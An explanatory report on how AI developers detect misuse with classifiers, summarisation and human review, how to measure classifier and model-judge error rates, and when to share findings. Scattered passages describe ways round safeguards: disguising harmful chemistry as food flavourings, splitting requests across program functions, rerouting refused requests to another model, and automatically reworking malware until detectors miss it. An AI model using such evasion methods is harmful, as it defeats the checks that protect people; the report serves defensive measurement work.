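# Sharing machine-generated findings of AI misuse and model risk: checks, human review and reliability

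## What a machine-generated risk finding is and who receives it

AI developers use software to look for dangerous uses of their products and dangerous traits in the products. A machine-generated risk finding is a statement produced by this software that a user, an attack method or a model poses a risk, together with the evidence for it. Many findings stay inside the company. Others go to a rival developer whose service the same person also uses, to the police, to a regulator, or into a published report. Developers have to decide which findings to share outside the company and how sure they need to be before sharing them.

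Software screens usage first because of the volume of traffic. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, counted 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June of that year. No team of investigators could read the traffic behind that many bans, let alone the traffic of all other users. A program therefore selects the cases that people review, so its mistakes affect which cases they see.

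### One conversation, from score to report

This case is invented, but each step has a real counterpart. A user spends three weeks getting a chatbot's help with a laboratory plan involving an animal virus. A few of the requests are about making the virus spread more easily between mammals. Most of the messages would look ordinary in any university department, such as requests to help with statistics, polish a paragraph or find a reference.

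The developer runs every exchange through a classifier, a program that scores a message, a conversation or an account for a given kind of harm. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as AI systems that accompany a model and detect and block dangerous, or potentially dangerous, uses. Potentially dangerous uses include a lot of legitimate science. In the invented case, the classifier gives one exchange a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, without reasons. The score is above the developer's cut-off, so the software blocks the answer and flags the account.

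A second language model then summarises the account's history. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described such a system at Anthropic in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). The system first condenses each exchange into a short structured note, then condenses hundreds of notes into an account-level summary that cites particular exchanges. This is meant to catch harm that isn't visible in any single message. For example, a request to click a button on a website may be part of software testing or one of thousands of fake clicks on an advertisement.

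Anthropic staff compared the notes on single exchanges with the originals and judged 96% of the notes accurate enough to decide whether there was harm. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The account-level summaries, which reviewers read first, were harder to measure, and Sumers and colleagues gave no comparable percentage for them. When reviewers agreed that a summary pointed to a violation, they then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because the model may cite exchanges that fit its summary, but it doesn't help catch violations in accounts that the summary wrongly cleared.

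Next an investigator opens the conversations. In this step, called human review, a person examines the underlying evidence as well as the score before anyone acts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) justifies the step by explaining that automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. In the invented case, the investigator finds that the virus plan has a plausible vaccine purpose. She also finds that payment details tie the account to eleven others behind a reseller, and that the user has been pasting blocked questions into another company's model.

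She bans the accounts and writes a report. The other company would want the account details and the technique, because its model may have answered requests that hers refused. A government would want to know who is behind the accounts and what they intend, but their intent is the part of the report she is least sure about.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case from May 2026. A biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to be hosted by a military research institute. The research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Although the classifier had stopped every exchange tied to the request, staff investigated further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and got around Anthropic's regional blocks. Its developers had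 set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI labs and government authorities. The operator returned within days. In the public version, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and wrote that it does not assert that the scientists intended harm. The classifier gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and the investigation produced nearly everything worth passing on.

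Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources, alongside the company's detection tools, as sources of findings. It describes attribution, or working out who is behind an activity, as a separate step that investigators take only where the evidence allows.

### Three kinds of finding and the cost of a mistake

The virus report is a misuse finding, meaning that it concerns a person, account or group using an AI system to do harm. A wrong finding can lead to an innocent user losing an account or being visited by the police. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes how, in autumn 2026, Anthropic's monitoring detected a threat, its human reviewers told the police, and a woman faced a felony charge. In August the company had also notified police about a San Francisco user who threatened its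 chief executive in a chat. Police neither arrested nor charged that user, though this does not mean the report was a mistake.

Withholding a finding can do far more harm. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told a Canadian minister that in June 2025 an automated system detected an account, people reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not refer it to the police. Canadian police allege that about eight months later the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

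The detection worked and people reviewed the finding, but it stayed inside the company because it did not meet the threshold for telling anyone else. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. She did not say how many harmless users the company would also refer to the police under the looser criteria, and that number matters just as much to anyone setting a threshold.

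A finding about an attack method or weakness usually concerns a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It doesn't have to accuse anyone, and the recipient can check it by running the attack again. But a result that holds for one model may not hold for another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. Hundreds worked reliably against the two weakest models, and none did against the two strongest.

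A developer that overestimates the severity of a jailbreak spends engineers' time on it unnecessarily and may tighten filters until they block legitimate work. Underestimating the severity leaves the model vulnerable. Sharing the finding is also risky, because a description detailed enough for the developer to test the jailbreak would also let other readers use it.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on four factors: how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the method applies, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain counts most, and a jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores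 zero on it. The draft deals with cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it while comments are open.

The remaining kind is the model assessment, a finding about what a model can do or tends to do, usually from a test. These findings often come from a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs or behaviour. Anthropic uses models to grade Claude's responses in its safety evaluations before release, with human review as an additional check.

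An error in a model assessment affects everyone who relies on the model, and both missed risks and false alarms are harmful. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that OpenAI quarantined an internal research model after an incident and put its largest planned training run on hold while it validated safeguards. Taking such steps over a false alarm would seriously disrupt a developer's work.

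False reassurance is harder to notice. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping with chemical or biological weapons as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company revised that past rating to low in August because the filters had been off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. The February assessment had not considered those platforms. The outside evaluation group METR reviewed another part of the same document and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the section did not adequately support its "very low" rating of the risk from AI that automates research. A better classifier or judge would not have fixed either problem, because the first was a gap in what Anthropic examined and the second was a weakness in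 its argument.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A recipient needs four easily confused quantities to judge how far to trust a flag. Suppose the developer in the invented case runs its classifier on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

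The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the tool flags, here 90 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Some sources instead give specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

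If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a tool with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is wrong about eleven of every twelve conversations it flags. The developer could truthfully tell a police force that the tool classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but this would mislead the police about how likely a flagged conversation is to be harmful. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, also depends on the base rate. If only ten of the 100,000 conversations were harmful and the tool's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall below 1%.

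When Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractors' platforms, it had a Claude model search the roughly 133 million exchanges from that period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reported. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to test it, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad ends.

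Whether the model was wrong 1,197 times depends on what "truly harmful" means. When a tester asks for a pathogen recipe, the text is harmful but the person is not, so a precision figure means little until someone has decided whether the tool is supposed to find harmful text or harmful people. Recall can't be calculated from these numbers either, because that would require a count of the harmful transcripts the model missed.

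Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000, roughly one in ten. This is evidence that many bans are wrong, but it isn't a classifier's error rate either, because the company bans accounts for many reasons, including use from a country it does not serve, and most banned users never appealed.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

How a finding leaves the company matters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one.

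| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |
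| Participants | Developers, researchers, governments | Developers, regulators, oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

The virus case could involve all of them. Banning the accounts is incident response. Telling the other developer about the reseller is information sharing, which the Forum's members do under a voluntary agreement from 2025. If the case met a law's definition of a reportable event, the developer would also have to send an incident report to an authority.

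The Frontier Model Forum argues that mixing these up does damage. It says companies will share less if joining a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, and authorities will get unreliable early reports if a reporting deadline assumes that somebody has already worked out the cause. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the kind of companies such duties would bind, so they have an interest in the narrow definitions they prefer. The point about deadlines is still a good one, particularly for machine-generated findings, where the evidence on the first day may be little more than a score.

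The Forum thinks near-misses and false positives mostly belong in the voluntary channel. That seems right, because if the virus plan turns out to be legitimate vaccine work, another developer whose classifier has flagged the same user would want to know.

A referral to the police doesn't fit the scheme well. It resembles incident reporting because it goes one way, to an authority, after a particular event. But in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI was applying its own criteria, and its information concerned a person's possible plan rather than a failure of an AI system. A lone user who talks about violence also falls outside the Forum's sharing categories, which cover exploitable flaws in models, threats aimed at the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

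The investigator with the virus report therefore has more than one possible recipient, and no single rule covers them all. Her employer has to decide when to pass on a finding like hers and what checks it needs first. Those checks start with how often the tool that flagged it is right.

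## Measuring how often a misuse classifier is right

A developer that knows the base rate and a classifier's recall and false positive rate can calculate its precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the standard formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that the tool flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that it flags by mistake.

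Suppose a developer's users hold 10 million conversations, and 100 of them are seriously harmful. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A second check, perhaps by a slower and more capable model, covers everything the classifier flagged and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
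|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

The classifier alone produces over a hundred false flags for each true one. The second check raises precision to about 30% but misses another nine or ten harmful conversations. Most of the conversations still flagged are harmless, which is one reason to have a person read them before anyone acts.

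The 2% figure assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. A developer might find that the second check wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless conversations, but the 10,000 harmless conversations that reach it are ones the first classifier flagged by mistake, and they probably include a lot of vaccine research and crime fiction. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of them, about 2,000 false flags remain and precision is about 4%.

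A second check is more likely to help if it uses different information. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic's summarisation system, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired a text classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity. Scores from the probe and the text classifier agreed less than scores from two text classifiers did. The researchers measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is better evidence that the pair won't miss the same attacks than that it won't raise the same false alarms.

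Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of harm. It is 950 for the classifier and 45 for the second check. Multiplying starting odds of about 1 to 100,000 by both gives 0.43 to 1, a probability of 30%, as in the table. To reach 90% precision without the second check, a classifier with 95% recall could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

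### When nobody knows the base rate

The formula needs a base rate, which a developer can't get from the number of flags alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It uses a standard correction for labelling mistakes, which subtracts the false positive rate from the share flagged and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate.

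In the running example, this correction recovers the 100 harmful conversations only if the developer knows the false positive rate almost exactly. If the rate is 0.099% instead of 0.1%, the same number of flags implies about 205 harmful conversations. If it is 0.101%, the estimate is negative.

Estimates of how often a model misbehaves have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses automatic labels to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy, and warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would report about ten violations per 100,000 turns even if there were none. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their labelling prompts to reduce false positives first, while keeping recall above a minimum.

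### Choosing a cut-off

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as a flag. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its free moderation model returns both yes-or-no flags and a score for each category of harm, so a company using the model can set its own cut-offs. A lower cut-off catches more harm but also flags more harmless users.

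One way to choose is to compare how bad the two mistakes are. If missing a harmful conversation is 500 times as bad as making an investigator read a harmless one, then any conversation with more than a 1-in-501 chance of being harmful (about 0.2%) is worth reading. By that standard, the classifier's flags are worth reading on average, since 0.9% of them are harmful. Flags just above the cut-off may not be, because precision is an average over strong and weak flags.

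A mistaken police report does far more harm than a wasted half-hour of reading, so reporting needs a much higher cut-off than review does. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expected more wrongful flags when OpenAI tightened its reporting after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. He said in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any such system has some threshold past which it treats a user as serious rather than role-playing.

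Developers often fix one error rate and accept whatever the other turns out to be. For the biology filter described in *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI limited misses by choosing a cut-off that caught at least 95% of biology-related content. Cunningham and colleagues instead limited disruption to users by setting cut-offs so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In their final system, the probe can flag more exchanges because it only passes them to a classifier that uses more compute. The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic, and the system refused 0.05%.

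A cut-off may also behave differently on new data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that caught 68% of attacks in the test, although its cut-off was meant to catch 80%.

Developers and researchers often summarise a classifier with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC measures ranking across all possible cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many alerts will be false when harm is rare. Another detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks and the cut-off was aimed at 80% recall, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% were attacks, its calculated precision was 0.4%. The result also depended on which harmless cases the test included,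 since the detector flagged harmless cases more often when they resembled attacks.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) criticises the same habit in criminal justice. Major validation studies of tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report this kind of ranking measure, but rarely precision at the cut-off in use.

### What a score of 0.93 means

The virus conversation in the invented case scored 0.93. That score corresponds to a 93% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 93% of conversations scoring around 0.93 are harmful. To test calibration, a developer groups recent conversations by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and compares the harmful share with the average score. When the harm is rare, most of the labeling should go to the highest-scoring groups, because the others will contain almost no harmful conversations.

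Training data is a common cause of poor calibration. Suppose a classifier was calibrated on a set in which half the conversations were harmful. A score of 0.93 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. In traffic where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a conversation with that score has about a one in 7,500 chance of being harmful. It may still belong near the front of the review queue, but another company that received only the score would greatly overestimate the chance of harm.

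A classifier can also give a wrong answer a high score. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a small classifier for detecting attacks on AI systems, on 19 bundles of files containing attacks. It labelled all 19 harmless and gave that label a score of at least 0.991 each time. It did catch three obvious jailbreak phrases. The test cut each bundle off after 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so the classifier may not have received every attack in full, but its high scores still didn't show whether the files were safe.

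### Finding the cases the classifier missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can label a random sample of the flags. Recall is harder, because the missed cases are in the unflagged traffic. In the running example, five harmful conversations remain among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer choosing at random would have to read about two million conversations to find a harmful one.

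Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. They group unflagged conversations by score, read a larger share of those near the cut-off, and weight each result by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose they read 2,500 of the 10,000 conversations just below the cut-off and find one harmful case, which counts as four because they read a quarter of that group. They also read 5,000 of the other 9.98 million and find none. Their best estimate is four missed cases, for a recall of about 96%.

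But finding no missed cases in a sample of 5,000 conversations is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.06%, or 6,000 missed cases in the low-scoring group. Recall could therefore be below 2%. Stratified sampling works well when the cases the classifier misses score just under the cut-off. It can't rule out a kind of harm the classifier scores as entirely ordinary, which is how it is likely to score a new attack.

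*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this design to check a classifier that decides which written security rules for a coding agent have a matching built-in control. People labelled 60 items from each of three groups, and each item represented about 63, 12 or 2.4 items in the full collection, depending on its group. The weighted estimates were 100% recall and 35% precision. One missed case in the most heavily weighted group would have counted as about 63, so the 100% recall estimate rests on rather little evidence.

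Pinterest's daily sampling is a more flexible version. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, with higher chances for items that have more views and higher risk scores, and then weight each result by the inverse of that item's chance. Their samples contained six to eleven times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. When they made the risk score worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed accurate but their confidence intervals widened by up to 63%. Violations made up 0.5% of items in that simulation, 500 times the share in the running example.

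Developers can also plant test cases in live traffic. Staff or contractors hold conversations that the classifier should flag, and the developer counts how many it catches. Anthropic ran a test like this by accident when its nuclear classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its red-teamers, who didn't know the company had deployed it. Anthropic did not publish how many prompts there were or how many the classifier missed. Planted cases test the whole process, including whether a flag reaches a reviewer, but they measure recall only for attacks that the testers thought of.

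Using a model to find the harmful cases can also distort the measurement. For OpenAI's image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.0* defines recall as the share of rule-breaking images that the safeguard caught. A model grader decides which images break the rules, by consensus over ten judgements, so any violations it overlooks are missing from the denominator. If the grader and the safeguard miss the same violations, measured recall will be too high, and repeating the grader's judgement ten times won't correct this.

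### How many checked cases support a claim

If a classifier wrongly flags a proportion p of harmless conversations, its chance of making no mistakes on 300 of them is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A perfect result on 300 harmless conversations therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the classifier wrongly flags less than about 1% of them overall. For larger samples with no mistakes, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases.

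For the running example, the table shows the highest false positive rate that a perfect test result would still allow, and what that rate would mean with 95 true flags.

| Harmless cases checked, no errors | False positive rate could be as high as | False flags in 10 million conversations | Precision could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 370,000 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
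| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 90% |

The first row is close to a real case. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic's nuclear classifier had identified 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries in tests, with no false positives. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the test used just over 300 synthetic prompts. Anthropic also gave an overall accuracy of 96.2%, which is consistent with the other two rates only if about 80 of the prompts were harmless.

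The result on the eighty harmless prompts is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 4%. It therefore can't support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, and the company did find false flags once it ran the classifier on real traffic. The recall figure is better supported because it is based on roughly 220 harmful prompts, which give a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%.

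These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the traffic the classifier will be used on. Three hundred rewordings of ten prompts are closer to ten independent cases than to three hundred. Synthetic prompts may also be unusually clear examples of harmful or harmless use, and adding more of them does not correct this.

### Why a measured rate goes out of date

A classifier's error rate describes the traffic it was measured on, and the rate can change when different people start using the product, even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one widely used test and 26% of those from a harder, graduate-level one. A developer that signs up a few university chemistry departments might therefore see its false flags rise sharply. Larger classifiers generally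 did better on such questions.

A new language can have the same effect, and an overall figure won't show it. OpenAI broke down its recall figures for the GPT-5.6 safeguards by subject and by whether the text was a prompt or an answer, but not by language.

Changing the protected model can also affect a classifier's accuracy, especially if the classifier reads the model's internal activity. OpenAI trains and tunes such classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. When a language model does the labelling, updating it can also change the measured results. Dobi and colleagues found differences in recall of ten percentage points or more between individual models, and they repeat their quality tests at every update.

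Attackers adapt to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful request through the functions of a computer program, or told the model to call chemicals food flavourings so that its answer looked innocent. Their newer classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes these tricks harder. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing the GPT-5.6 safeguards, often within hours, though it had more access to the safeguards' workings than a real attacker would.

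Attackers can also automate this adaptation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer did. The group was evading antivirus tools, but attackers could use the same method against a misuse classifier or any other detector they can query repeatedly. When the method succeeds, the detector raises fewer flags, which a developer that only counts flags could mistake for a fall in misuse.

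Software can warn a developer of some shifts in a classifier's traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested one such alarm on four safety classifiers. The alarm caught 91.5% of the shifts and went off in 5.6% of the control runs, where nothing had changed. When an alarm goes off, the developer has good reason to label a fresh sample, which is still needed to measure the new error rate.

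### Scoring a message and scoring an account

A frequent user's risk of being falsely flagged can be much higher than the false positive rate per conversation. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If any single flag counted against an account, the accounts affected would mostly be those of the heaviest users.

Requiring several flags per account could solve this if false flags fell at random. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, and ten of those accounts each have ten harmful conversations. A rule that selects accounts with three or more flags would almost certainly select all ten. If false flags were random, it would also select fewer than one harmless account on average, so precision would be above 90%.

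But false flags cluster on people whose work resembles misuse. At the 26% false-flag rate for graduate-level chemistry, a chemist with 20 such conversations has a 92% chance of reaching three flags. A hundred such chemists would lower precision to about 10%. Repeated flags show that something on the account keeps triggering the classifier, but someone still has to find out what it is.

Account scoring can still reveal a user who keeps rewording a blocked request. OpenAI says it may act on patterns such as repeated attempts at exploit chaining, which combines several software flaws into one attack. It also calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain". OpenAI lets a business that serves many people through one account attach an identifier to each end user, so that one person's flags don't count against everyone else.

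Determined users can also spread their work over several accounts. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes harmful workflows assembled from permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI gives its monitors more context and applies a stricter refusal policy. This probably improves recall for accounts already under suspicion, but does little to catch misuse by a new account that looks ordinary.

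### The error rates developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic published several figures for deployed safeguards in 2025 and 2026, but the tests differ too much for the figures to show whose classifier is better.

| Safeguard | Test cases | Published result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology topic filter, July 2025 | Sample resembling live traffic, with synthetic labels | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% | False positive rate |
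| OpenAI, biology reasoning monitor, July 2025 | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% | Harmful share of the test set, rates on live traffic |
| Anthropic, nuclear classifier, August 2025 | Just over 300 synthetic prompts | Recall 94.8%, no false positives | Rates on live traffic |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's weapons classifier, December 2025 | Live traffic | 0.05% of queries flagged | Precision and recall on live traffic |
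| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 monitors, July 2026 | Difficult real and synthetic cases | Recall 94.8% for biology, 80.6% for cyber | Precision, false positive rate |

The topic filter's 73.7% precision is the share of flagged conversations that were about biology, a common and usually harmless topic. The reasoning monitor judges whether a conversation is dangerous, but its 64.7% precision is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases were harmful. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If a tenth were harmful, that figure falls to about 5%. OpenAI deliberately filled the test set with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so neither rate would apply to ordinary users.

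Anthropic's 0.05% is the only figure in the table from live traffic. Since nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, half the rate in the running example. Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper. That comparison overstates what the new design achieved, because their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. In a separate test of resistance to attack, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't measure recall.

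For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took its test cases from production traffic, its own investigations and synthetic examples. The difficult cases may make recall look worse than it would be on typical misuse, but the investigators could only contribute misuse they had already found. The missing false positive rate matters because OpenAI wrote that the cyber safeguards on its largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier safeguards, and can get in the way of harmless users.

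Some published measures combine different kinds of error into one number, and a reader can't separate them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 score of 82.9% for the larger open model on a moderation test. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so the same score could come from a tool that misses a lot or from one that flags too much. Buyers of classifiers for child abuse images often have even less information. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, an engineer choosing between products typically can't find out how they perform on AI-generated images.

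The results in the table don't show how many live flags turned out to be real misuse, which is what another developer or a police force would most want to know. Measuring this would take fairly little work. A developer could estimate its classifier's precision to within about five or six percentage points by reading 300 randomly chosen flags.

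## Testing a model that grades other models

When developers assess a model, they often report the share of test transcripts that a model judge marked unsafe. That share includes the judge's mistakes, so anyone deciding whether to pass the result on needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

### From transcript to score

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes its judging procedure in enough detail to follow. The researchers gave 15 reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, about 41,000 prompts each from public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. They graded the reasoning and the answer separately.

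The rubric has twenty safety principles, such as physical harm, child safety and legal compliance, each scored from 1 to 5. For physical harm, a text scores 1 if it discourages violence, 3 if it describes harmful acts in detail without instructions, 4 if it gives step-by-step instructions, and 5 if it gives detailed help with weapons or mass harm.

A single prompt gives the judge all twenty scales, the user's request and the text to grade. The judge must return twenty scores, each with a reason of at most twenty words, in a format that a program can read. If any scores are missing or invalid, the program rejects the reply or prompts the judge again.

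Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 independently graded every text. Li and colleagues averaged the two scores for each principle and counted a text as seriously unsafe if any average reached 4.

Because the two judges' scores are averaged, a text that gets 5 for physical harm from one judge and 2 from the other scores 3.5 and passes. But a harmless text can fail on any of twenty principles. If the chance of wrongly failing each one were 1%, and the mistakes were independent, 18% of harmless texts would fail on at least one principle.

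The result also depends on which text the judge receives. Sometimes a model worked through a dangerous method in its reasoning and then refused, so a judge given only the answer would have recorded a safe refusal. All 15 models scored worse on average for their reasoning than for their answers, though the largest gap was only 0.03 points.

A useless answer can also be scored as safe. Li and colleagues tried to make models safer by adjusting their internal activity. For one model, the setting with the best safety score produced repetitive or off-topic text. They found this by reading the outputs, and rejected the setting.

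### Why 95% agreement can mean little

To validate a judge, people grade a sample of the transcripts it graded, using the same rubric and ideally without seeing its scores. The simplest comparison is the share of transcripts on which the judge and a person agree. That share is misleading when unsafe transcripts are rare, as in this invented sample of 100.

| | Person: unsafe | Person: safe | Total |
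|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge: safe | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The judge and the person agreed on 95 of the 100 transcripts, but the judge flagged only one of the four that the person called unsafe. A judge that called everything safe would have agreed with the person on 96.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

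Chance agreement is how often the judge and the person would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. The judge labels 3% of transcripts unsafe and the person 4%. Both would label a transcript unsafe 0.12% of the time (0.03 × 0.04) and safe 93.12% of the time (0.97 × 0.96), so chance agreement is 93.24%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

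If about half the transcripts had been unsafe and the two had still disagreed on five, kappa would have been about 0.90. A developer that validates its judge on a balanced sample therefore can't assume the same kappa where unsafe transcripts are rare.

Kappa has weaknesses too. In the invented sample it depends heavily on four transcripts, and if the judge had caught one more of them, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.48. Kappa also stays the same if the judge's and the person's labels are swapped, so it doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. The four counts in the table are more useful to a recipient than either summary, because the recipient can also use them to calculate the judge's recall and false positive rate.

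### How well judges agree with people, and with each other

Li and colleagues had three people grade a balanced sample of 80 texts. For final answers, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.74 between the model judges and the people, and 0.68 between one person and another. For reasoning, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62. The judges could therefore reasonably replace one human grader on this material.

The evidence for any single principle is weaker. Eighty texts graded on twenty principles give 1,600 comparisons, but the twenty scores for each text aren't independent, and probably few of the texts involved, say, election interference.

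*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether answers to harmful questions were accurate. On 100 answers, the model agreed with people 95% to 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92. This task was fairly easy because the model had a reference answer for comparison. Agreement with people was lower when a model judge sorted refusals by their reason, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73.

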